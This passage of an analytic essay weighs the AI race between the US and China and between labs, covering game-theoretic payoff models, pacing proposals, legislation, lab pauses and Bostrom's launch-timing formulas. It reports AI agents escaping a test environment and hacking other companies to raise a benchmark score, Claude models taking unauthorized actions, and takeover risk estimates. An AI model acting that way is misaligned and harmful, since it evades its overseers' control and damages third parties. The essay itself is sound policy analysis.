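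Now a country whose rival holds back gets 3 whether it races or not. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is therefore no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the rival does. But racing is still the better choice if the country has any doubt that its rival will hold back. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* to the country and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), which is larger unless *p* is 1.

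The final change raises each side's payoff from 3 to 5 when both hold back. If countries cooperated, they could share safety research and agree on rules for dangerous projects, and war would be less likely. If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is now worth 5*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + 1, so it does better by holding back when *p* is more than one in three. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back only if it is confident enough that the other will too.

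Katzke and Futerman also describe the race as a trust dilemma. In their example, a country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only the other races. With those numbers, it should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will hold back too. They conclude that inspections under a treaty would not have to be perfect. But they chose their numbers to illustrate the point, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did, so neither threshold is an estimate of how much trust China and the United States need.

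The first two changes make racing look worse, but holding back becomes the better choice for a country with ordinary doubts about its rival only with the last change, the higher payoff for cooperation. So someone who thinks China and the United States will never keep an agreement can accept everything Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say about the dangers and still want to race.

The dangers alone would be enough only if a race were worse for a country than losing to its rival. In a footnote, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that human extinction may be far worse than domination by a rival, but they leave this out of their numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares would put a very large negative number in the bottom row.

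### If the risk is only moderate

Someone who favours racing can reply that who wins matters a great deal if the risk of catastrophe is moderate. The philosopher William MacAskill, who doesn't argue for racing, puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40%. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defends the book by arguing that nobody can be more than 90% sure that a race would end well, so the chance of ruin is at least 10%. MacAskill answered that the book doesn't argue for a 10% chance of ruin. He also said he knew of nobody who put the risk at 10% and thought a global moratorium was the only way to reduce it.

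He is right that the lower figure changes the argument. A 10% chance of killing everyone is a very good reason to look for an alternative to a race. But the winner's intentions and precautions could still matter, because the risk may be 10% with a careful developer and 30% with a careless one.

Estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, vary even more. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), he puts the risk of an AI takeover at anywhere from 7% under the best conditions to 75% under the worst, depending on how much time and political support developers have for handling the danger. In the best case, strong international cooperation allows ten years for safety work. In a less favourable one, the US government secures one to three years. In still less favourable cases, a leading company uses a lead of two to nine months, or a small team inside a company does what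 it can with limited computing power.

If Greenblatt is roughly right, Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong that it doesn't matter who wins. But in his estimates, the risk is lower when developers have more time and are willing to use it. A careful company that wins by skipping its safety work raises its risk towards 75%, so racing helps only if the winner then uses its lead for safety work.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States would do so. They point out that Aschenbrenner's plan requires China not to attack while the lead grows, and then either to accept American terms or to be defeated without unbearable harm. It also requires an American government that cares about safety, and they think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned. A future government might care more, so this objection applies only to racing under present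 conditions.

### If the rival will not stop

The reply to the critics that is hardest to dismiss is that a rival can still build superintelligence if a country refuses to race. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing is rational. The United States thinks that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it does not, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one. It thinks China's AI would either escape control or give China total dominance, and it considers these outcomes equally bad. It therefore builds superintelligence because it prefers a 10% risk to a 20% risk.

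The example leaves out war, which Katzke and Futerman take very seriously. Suppose racing, unlike holding back, could also start a war as bad as the other outcomes. If the chance of war were above about 11%, the total risk from racing would exceed 20%, and the United States would do better to hold back. In either case, they argue, both countries would prefer that neither built it. That is a reason to seek an agreement, but it does not settle what the United States should do if China refuses one.

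*Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, by Roussel, Lauwaert, Leonard Dung and colleagues (2026), shows how much depends on how bad a government thinks a catastrophe would be compared with defeat. In its model, two countries can each race or pause. If a racing country wins, there is a 15% chance that its AI causes a catastrophe. Pausing removes that risk but makes the country less likely to win. A country scores 1 for winning safely and, where the winner takes everything, 0 if its rival wins safely. A catastrophe lowers both countries' scores by *C*, so a higher *C* makes catastrophe worse relative to defeat.

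Their formulas give two thresholds for equally matched countries when there is little uncertainty about the technology. If *C* is below about 1.6, both countries race, even if they know it may end badly. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above 8.9, each pauses regardless of what the other does. A government that considers foreign domination almost as bad as extinction has a *C* near zero, so arguments about the dangers of racing won't persuade it to pause unless it also changes its mind about that comparison.

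If one country is well ahead, the model can also produce an outcome that particularly worries race advocates. The leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the weaker country races because it can catch up only by taking risks. Roussel and colleagues quote a similar warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that a moratorium by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

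Companies may also keep racing when it is bad for them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which firms race if the market is large enough, even though they should expect success to leave them worse off. Persuading each firm that the race is self-defeating would not end it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race no matter what. They think such certainty is unrealistic, partly because a country's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race. That may be true, but a government has to decide before it knows how its rival will respond. The objection that the rival might race anyway therefore still applies to anyone who wants one country to stop alone, unless they expect, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that everyone will die whichever country wins. The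 objection is much weaker against a proposal for both countries to stop together.

A careful country can also reduce the danger from its rival's AI without trying to build its own first. Rendall and colleagues recommend that countries share whatever they learn about aligning AI, since no government wants a rival to lose control of a superintelligence. They cite a Cold War precedent, in which the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Sharing would help if the rival were merely careless and took the time to use what it received. It could make things worse if the rival wanted superintelligence for conquest.

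## The case for slowing the leading developers together

During 2026, many people inside the leading AI companies came to support pacing, a middle course between racing ahead and slowing down alone. Careful developers would remain among the makers of the most capable AI, but all of these makers would limit how fast their systems improved so that safety work could keep up.

If two developers are three months apart and each takes an extra six months to study its system, the leader is still three months ahead at the end, and both know more about what they have built. But this works only if both really wait and nobody else overtakes them in the meantime.

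### The employees' letter

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

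A week later, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They said each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing all the leading developers together.

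According to the programmer Simon Willison, 1,324 people signed the letter. They include Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed it. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post in Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, reproduces an early count of 546 signatures from Anthropic (about 10% of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (about 3%) and 199 from Google and its DeepMind laboratory (about 2%). The signatories were a small minority of staff, but many were senior researchers and executives.

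The letter did not call for anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz thought this was one of its strengths, because people who disagreed about the size of the danger could still agree to prepare for it. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, found the letter too mild. He wrote that some experts put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at 2% to 20% and others put it above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he said, the authorities would close it immediately.

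The signatories need the government partly because competitors that agree among themselves to hold back their products may break antitrust law, an obstacle Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned when he signed. A law that applies to every company avoids this problem. It also changes the incentives in the prisoner's dilemma, because a company gains little by finishing first if a regulator can stop it from using the result.

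### Amodei's plan

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. One was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, which he thought had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The other was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within six to twelve months, a group of agents that behaved just as badly but were more capable could take over the entire internet by infecting computers and controlling them remotely. Amodei had seen little point in a slowdown in 2023, but he now thought developers could make good use of an extra year or two.

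He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check that they comply.

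The steps can overlap. Anthropic committed itself to the first one straight away and has since begun working with such evaluators.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Amodei rejected a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. He said Anthropic would stop building AI if it no longer believed that. His point about authoritarian states is also Leopold Aschenbrenner's main reason for racing, so Amodei accepts much of the argument for racing.

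Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company at the frontier changes how its rivals behave. He says the aim is not to build a safe AI before a rival finishes an unsafe one, which is how the careful developer helps in the race argument. Anthropic publishes safety techniques that its rivals can copy, and it attracts talented people who want to work for a responsible company. When recruits tell Amodei that they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

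Amodei concedes that there is "a real tension" in this strategy. A company has more influence over the others when it leads, but leading also accelerates the field. He adds in a footnote that the strategy still works for a company that is not in the lead, though less powerfully. This makes it harder to justify pushing the frontier forward. If a company in close second place keeps most of its influence, it could let others advance the frontier and still spread its safety practices. The recruiting stories are some evidence that Anthropic influences its rivals, but they can't show whether that influence outweighs the extra speed.

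### A speed limit in law

The November essay also outlines legislation for frontier AI, based on five principles. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets them out:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government can block a model's release, its internal use or its training.
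3. Outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A "speed limit" prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Its researchers could keep using older models, so progress would continue, but each gain in ability would take longer to contribute to the next.

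In September, Amodei had considered two methods for the fifth principle. Regulators could limit the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable, or they could set capability thresholds and block any model that passed one without matching improvements in safety and security. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*, a newsletter post about the essay, that Amodei now prefers thresholds because they reward companies for making their models safer. Parekh points out that thresholds, together with the power to block training, come close to a licence to train frontier AI.

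OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours later. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that they did not propose a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or describe any penalty. The plan therefore depends on companies trusting each other to comply, which they have little reason to do.

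Amodei's plan has an enforcer, but an American law would not bind Chinese companies. In an earlier post, Parekh reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Suppose the waiting period delays each new generation of American models by its full length and does not delay Chinese models at all. At 60 days per generation, a six-month lead lasts three generations and a twelve-month lead lasts six. At 90 days, they last two and four. This is close to the worst case, because companies would keep making other improvements while they waited. Even so, American companies could not slow down alone for long without losing the lead Amodei wants to keep.

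His answer is to slow China down as well. He would combine the domestic rules with strong export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and would stop Chinese companies from renting computing power in foreign data centres. He also wants better protection against the theft of models and a crackdown on the distillation of American models. If these measures widened the American lead by three months, they would make up for one 90-day waiting period. His plan therefore depends on controls that have so far left China less than a year behind the American companies.

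### Who sets the pace

Some critics doubt that a company in the race should design the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but thinks all his September proposals would benefit Anthropic. Anthropic was then winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale.

Karpf objects most specifically to the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compared with the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. But the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators at an AI company would have the same skills as its staff and work in the same office, where even entry-level jobs can pay around $400,000. Evaluators paid as much as the staff would depend on money from people deeply invested in the company, and Karpf expects that those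 paid a fifth as much would eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

The November essay answers part of this. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that doesn't comply can endanger the public. Under his second principle, the government could stop a model, which an evaluator working at a company's invitation cannot do. Karpf's worry about pay still applies to the evaluators inside the companies. Public funding might help, and so might a rule against evaluators taking a job at a company soon after evaluating it.

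A related charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself and keep out competitors. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, has said that Amodei wants a "DMV" for AI, after the American offices that license drivers. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones (Fortune, 2026). Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or cover only the most advanced models.

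These exemptions protect small companies only while they stay small. A company trying to catch up with the leaders would come under the rules as it got close, and if everyone at the frontier slowed down equally, the leaders would stay in front. Amodei sees it as an advantage that developers could pace themselves without sacrificing their commercial position. His speed limit is harder to explain as a way of protecting Anthropic, because it would apply most heavily to whichever company had the best model and relied most on AI to do its research.

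On June 4, 2026, Anthropic called for an option to slow or pause frontier development. Fudan University (2026) notes that the company had reportedly filed for its share sale days earlier. A company that calls its own product dangerously powerful may impress investors as well as regulators. This possible motive is a reason to check Anthropic's proposals carefully, but it does not make them wrong.

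### Whether pacing is enough

Critics who are more worried about AI think Amodei wants far too little. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports much of the proposed legislation and agrees with Amodei that states should remain free to pass stronger laws and that companies should remain liable for harm. But he objects that Amodei asserts without argument that good choices can make the risks very small. He also argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead the Race to the Top on safety, and that its example encourages others to join both races. He considers this a bad trade-off because he thinks even Anthropic's safety standards are badly inadequate.

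Amodei also announced that Anthropic would try out a 14-day waiting period of its own. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calculated that if people had six more generations of models before AI escaped their control, these waits would add up to 84 days, or less than three months. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law, the same calculation gives about 12 to 18 months. That delay would be much more useful, but it is at least as long as the American lead over China.

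Häggström believes that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do. In a recent debate, he sides with those who want companies to "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", or SURA. Scott Alexander argued against this in *Against SURA*, and Mowshowitz defended SURA in reply. One worry about stopping alone is that a company can do this only once. If nobody follows, it has given up its influence and the race goes on without it. Someone who shares Häggström's view of the danger may think stopping is still worth trying, but Amodei believes that careful developers can make the risks very small, so he sees much more to lose.

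On November 18, critics organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" in a published statement and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who favour faster development. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. People who disagree about how fast AI should develop could still agree that Anthropic's conduct did not match its warnings.

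### Whether people can slow a technology down

Both Amodei and the supporters of racing treat a full stop as unrealistic. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) argued that people worried about AI had given up on slowing it too easily. They had been willing to spend years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence before anyone built a bad one, yet they dismissed coordinating a large number of people as too ambitious. She thought that the first guess about whether slowing AI was right should be "probably", and that people should judge slowing AI by the standards they applied to technical work.

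Her main evidence is that people often hold back valuable technologies. Almost nobody pursues human cloning or the genetic modification of babies, although these might make a country more competitive and countries have not explicitly coordinated to avoid them. Someone in China went to prison for editing babies' genes. Early researchers in genetic engineering agreed to a moratorium and then to guidelines that prohibited certain experiments. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. That ban may have been a terrible mistake, but it shows that caution can delay even very useful research for decades.

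Grace also argued that coordination does not require a world treaty. Researchers can refuse to do certain work, funders can move their money, companies can publish less and governments can restrict the supply of chips. None of these measures would stop every dangerous project, but Grace thought people were too quick to call them worthless for that reason, since they might still usefully delay some projects.

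Grace's examples refute the claim that people always build what they can, but in most of them, such as human cloning, the first country to succeed would not expect to dominate the others, as it might with AI. AI companies also have far more money at stake. Axios reports that about 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI. Grace replies that nobody has a reason to build a machine that will probably kill its builders. But that gives developers a reason to stop only if they believe the machine would kill them, and the developers who matter most think they can make AI safe.

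Some events since 2022 support her. She described a community that hardly discussed slowing AI down, and four years later the heads of two leading companies were publicly asking for a slowdown, though their actions have been more modest.

### The companies' promises and pauses

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause on its own, and the organisers of the November statement criticised it for doing so. Such a commitment is supposed to bind a company when stopping would hurt its business. If the company can withdraw it beforehand, its rivals have little reason to rely on it. That is the best argument for Amodei's view that only a law can hold everyone to the same rules, and it is also a reason to doubt the value of Anthropic's newer promises.

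OpenAI has stopped some of its work several times. Altman said that the Hugging Face incident had forced the company to pause training. On August 18, it announced another pause, which Axios reported would last two weeks and affect some of its reinforcement learning, a method that trains AI by rewarding success. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's response that its own guardrails prevented behaviour that might call for such a pause.

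About two weeks later, Anthropic paused some of its own training because its Claude models had taken unauthorised actions. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and each team had to meet security criteria before it could return to its old work. These criteria made it harder to resume on schedule if the problem was still unsolved.

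OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has since kept live internet access out of its frontier training. Altman and Brockman say the pause came "at a real competitive cost", and use this to argue for shared rules that would keep cautious companies from falling behind.

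The pauses show that a leading company can stop for days or weeks despite the race. But each pause followed an incident that the company could not ignore, so they are little evidence of what it would do if a model only might be dangerous. Fortune (2026) observed in September that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that customers left for a more capable model. This is roughly what Amodei's Race to the Top predicts, but it also suggests that the risk of losing customers limits how far such a race can go.

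Anthropic's training delay is better evidence, because Amodei says no incident caused it. The company postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and protect it better from theft. It was also moving more than 100 people, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" for a race in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead.

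Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors might react differently to a year-long delay. But the rise counts against the idea that any delay lowers a company's share price.

The 14-day waiting period shows more clearly how much competition limits Anthropic. Amodei wants the law to require every company to wait at least 60 days, but Anthropic is willing to wait less than a quarter of that time on its own. He also describes its voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. He may be right that a longer wait would make the company lose its place at the frontier, but if so, the public can't expect much more from voluntary pacing.

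### What governments have agreed to

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, is the broadest agreement so far. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. Companies monitor what their models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and after release. They should also make sure the models do not hack other systems.
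2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

None of these four layers limits how fast a company may develop its models. The accord does make one of the conditions for pacing a little easier to meet, because outside auditors could later check whether a company was observing a speed limit. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could discuss a speed limit at those meetings. But the accord is voluntary, and its supporters disagree about what comes next. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

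Congress might go further after January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University quoted by Stanton, expects them to try to regulate AI and the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so a federal limit on the pace of AI development would need many Republican votes or a different president.

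International coordination has advanced least. In September 2026, around the time of a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed this in his second essay. A hotline could help each government learn of the other's accidents before they spread, and regular use might build some of the trust that a larger agreement would need. But it does not require either country to slow down, or give either a way to check the other's pace. Trump, who answered Amodei's first call for a slowdown by stressing the need to win, is unlikely to offer China a joint limit on the pace of development.

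## The case for moving fast early and pausing before launch

If superintelligence would save lives, slowing its development means more people die. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and Bostrom (2026), in the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argued that a superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths. This reason for speed would apply even if only one developer existed. In 2003, he had instead wanted superintelligence soon because of the threat from nanotechnology.

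### Surgery or Russian roulette

Some critics compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom compares it to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. The operation may kill the patient at once, but without it a small daily risk of death keeps adding up. The patient can also wait for a better surgeon, but may die before the operation.

His simplest model allows only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average living person has about 40 years left, since global life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age a little over 30. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy at that rate is about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

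(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever *x* is below about 97%. A 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years, slightly more than the 40 that people already have.

The result depends on how much life superintelligence adds. If it adds only 20 years, the risk threshold falls from 97% to 33%. In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom said he had picked the 1,400-year figure somewhat arbitrarily. He also said the model shows only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk is acceptable, and that it ignores much else people care about.

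### How long to wait

The next model lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year. If the risk is 20% and research removes a tenth of it annually, waiting a year lowers it by two percentage points. But in the model one person in 40 dies during that year, and each loses an 80% chance of a very long life, so waiting also lowers the average person's chance of that life by about two points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, so it is almost time to launch.

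In general, Bostrom's formula recommends launching once the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400) and *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. The table gives this threshold for several speeds of research, followed by the best delay for three starting risks.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Delay from 20% | Delay from 50% | Delay from 80% |
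|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the model, an early launch is best when safety research is either very slow or very fast, and the longest delays come in between. When research is slow, waiting reduces the risk little while people keep dying. When it is fast, most of the danger is gone within a couple of years. If the risk starts at 50% and research removes 1% of it a year, it is best to launch at once with the full 50% remaining, but if research removes 90% a year, it is best to wait 20 months, until the risk is 1%.

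Bostrom then adds other features of how people value their lives, and some of them change the best delay a great deal. If the starting risk is 50% and research removes 1% of it a year, the basic model favors launching immediately. If people value each year of life 3% less than the year before, the centuries they might gain count for less, and the best delay becomes 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, launching immediately is best again. If people are also somewhat averse to gambling with their lifespans, the best delay is 4.4 years. When research halves the risk every year, the best delay stays between 3.2 and 3.9 years under the same changes. The best delay is therefore fairly stable if safety research is fast, but depends on contestable assumptions about values if it is slow.

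The model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes that everyone has the same constant death rate of 2.5% a year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or under 0.8% of the world's roughly eight billion people. With the actual death rate, the threshold for research that removes 10% of the risk a year falls from 19% to about 6%. A developer starting at 20% risk would then wait for years instead of eight months. This correction matters less for long delays, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

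The best date also differs from person to person. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, then under the formula someone who expects to live ten more years should accept a risk of about 48%, and someone who expects to live 60 more years should accept about 13%. Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and often less time to wait.

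### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In the models so far, every year of safety research is equally useful. Bostrom thinks the research will go fastest just after AGI exists and before anyone deploys it widely. Until AGI exists, researchers can only develop theories and study weaker systems. After that, they can test the real system and use its abilities in their research. Whether more capable AI makes safety research easier is an empirical question. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall", followed by diminishing returns as researchers solve the easier problems.

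His main scenarios divide the time after AGI arrives into four stages. Research reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, then 25% for one year, then 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. If the risk is 50% when AGI arrives, it falls to about 35% after 3.6 months and 26% after 1.3 years. Over the next five years, at the 5% rate, it falls only to about 20%.

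The following table gives the best pause after AGI arrives if research removes 5% of the risk a year, both before AGI and during the third stage. The starting risks are for a launch today, so they will have fallen by the time a later AGI arrives.

| AGI arrives | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| In 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
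| In 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| In 20 years | None | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |

Many of the pause lengths the model produces are exactly 3.6 months or 1.3 years because the assumed rate of progress drops at those points. The model therefore gives a reason to pause while research is going unusually well, but the length of the pause depends mostly on Bostrom's guess about how long the fast progress will last.

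He summarizes the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Just as a ship can cross open water quickly but should slow down as it docks, developers should move quickly towards AGI, then be ready to slow down while they scale it up and deploy it.

The case for moving fast early is weaker than the case for pausing before launch. Suppose the risk today is 50% and AGI is due in five years. If AGI can be brought forward, the best plan in the model is to have it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch. Without the acceleration, the best plan is to launch after 6.3 years. The faster plan has a risk of about 26% instead of 20%, but it means five fewer years of ordinary deaths. Having AGI immediately but still waiting 6.3 years to launch would also leave the risk at 20%. Reaching AGI sooner makes the launch safer only if the final pause would otherwise be too short to use the windfall.

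Bostrom thinks that the date of AGI is hard to change and that a small change to the final pause probably matters more than an equally small change to that date.

He also considers what developers should do if they don't know how dangerous their system is. They test it each time research has reduced the risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing a test equals the current risk. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass four times out of five, so a single pass means little, but a run of failures is a strong warning. The best plan is then a rule for responding to test results instead of a fixed launch date. In the scenario where AGI exists now and the third stage is slow, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. Testing helps only if the people in charge will delay the launch when the system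 fails.

### Whether a race would allow the pause

Bostrom's plan requires someone who is able to pause development just before launch. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its own lead to pause, because this requires no new regulator and the pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he thought it unclear who was ahead, and estimated any lead at a few months. A 3.6-month pause might fit within that lead, but a 1.3-year pause would require rivals to stop too.

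Hurrying towards AGI and then failing to pause could leave everyone worse off. The next table applies his rates of safety progress and his 2.5% death rate to the earlier example, with a risk of 50% today. Each cell gives the risk at launch, then the chance that an average person alive today survives both the wait and the launch.

| | 1.3-year pause | No pause |
|---|---|---|
| AGI immediately | 26% risk, 72% survive | 50% risk, 50% survive |
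| AGI in five years | 20% risk, 68% survive | 39% risk, 54% survive |

Hurrying raises a living person's chance of survival by about three percentage points if the pause is certain and lowers it by about four if there will be no pause, so it helps only if the chance of a pause is above roughly 55%. At the actual death rate of under 0.8% a year, waiting five years for AGI gives better odds than hurrying even if the pause is guaranteed, about 76% against 73%. These figures cover only survival. Someone who expects a far better life after superintelligence, or who cares much more about the near future than the distant one, has a further reason to hurry.

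A long pause may also carry a danger that the model omits. In the model, AI can cause a catastrophe only at launch, but OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026 while the company was still testing them. A more capable system might do far more damage from inside a laboratory, so some of the months when researchers learn most could also be among the most dangerous. Bostrom suggests running the system in constrained conditions and raising its capabilities slowly. He also warns that systems close to AGI could help people make biological weapons or push countries towards war. In the scenario where AGI exists now and the risk is 20%, a doubling of the death rate once AGI arrived would shorten the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.6 months.

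If the United States and China are in a close race, he suggests that both suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres are idle. This is close to what supporters of pacing want, but it would come later and last for a limited time.

### Existing people and future generations

Bostrom's calculations count only the interests of people alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. In these calculations, a catastrophe that kills everyone is bad because eight billion people lose the rest of their lives, and the loss of all later generations adds nothing. He did not say this was the right way to decide, and he left the analysis that includes future people for later work. In 2003, he had found that if future people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they lower the risk of extinction.

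A simpler model by Binder (2021), which Bostrom cites, shows how much this choice matters. Binder seeks to maximise the chance that humanity survives and builds an aligned superintelligence. Waiting improves the chance that the AI is safe, but it also exposes humanity to other threats. The hazard is the rate at which these threats cause a catastrophe, given that none has occurred yet. The best time to launch is when the yearly percentage growth in the chance that the AI is safe equals the yearly hazard.

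If the yearly hazard is *h* and research reduces the AI risk at a yearly rate *r*, the rule is to launch when the risk falls to *h* / (*h* + *r*). With a hazard of 0.1% and a research rate of 10%, that threshold is about 1%. Bostrom's threshold for similar research was 19%. The two formulas are almost the same, and the thresholds differ almost entirely because Bostrom's uses a 2.5% yearly chance that a given person dies instead of a 0.1% yearly chance of losing humanity. A government that saw a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction would launch when the AI risk was about 9%, well before launching was in humanity's interest.

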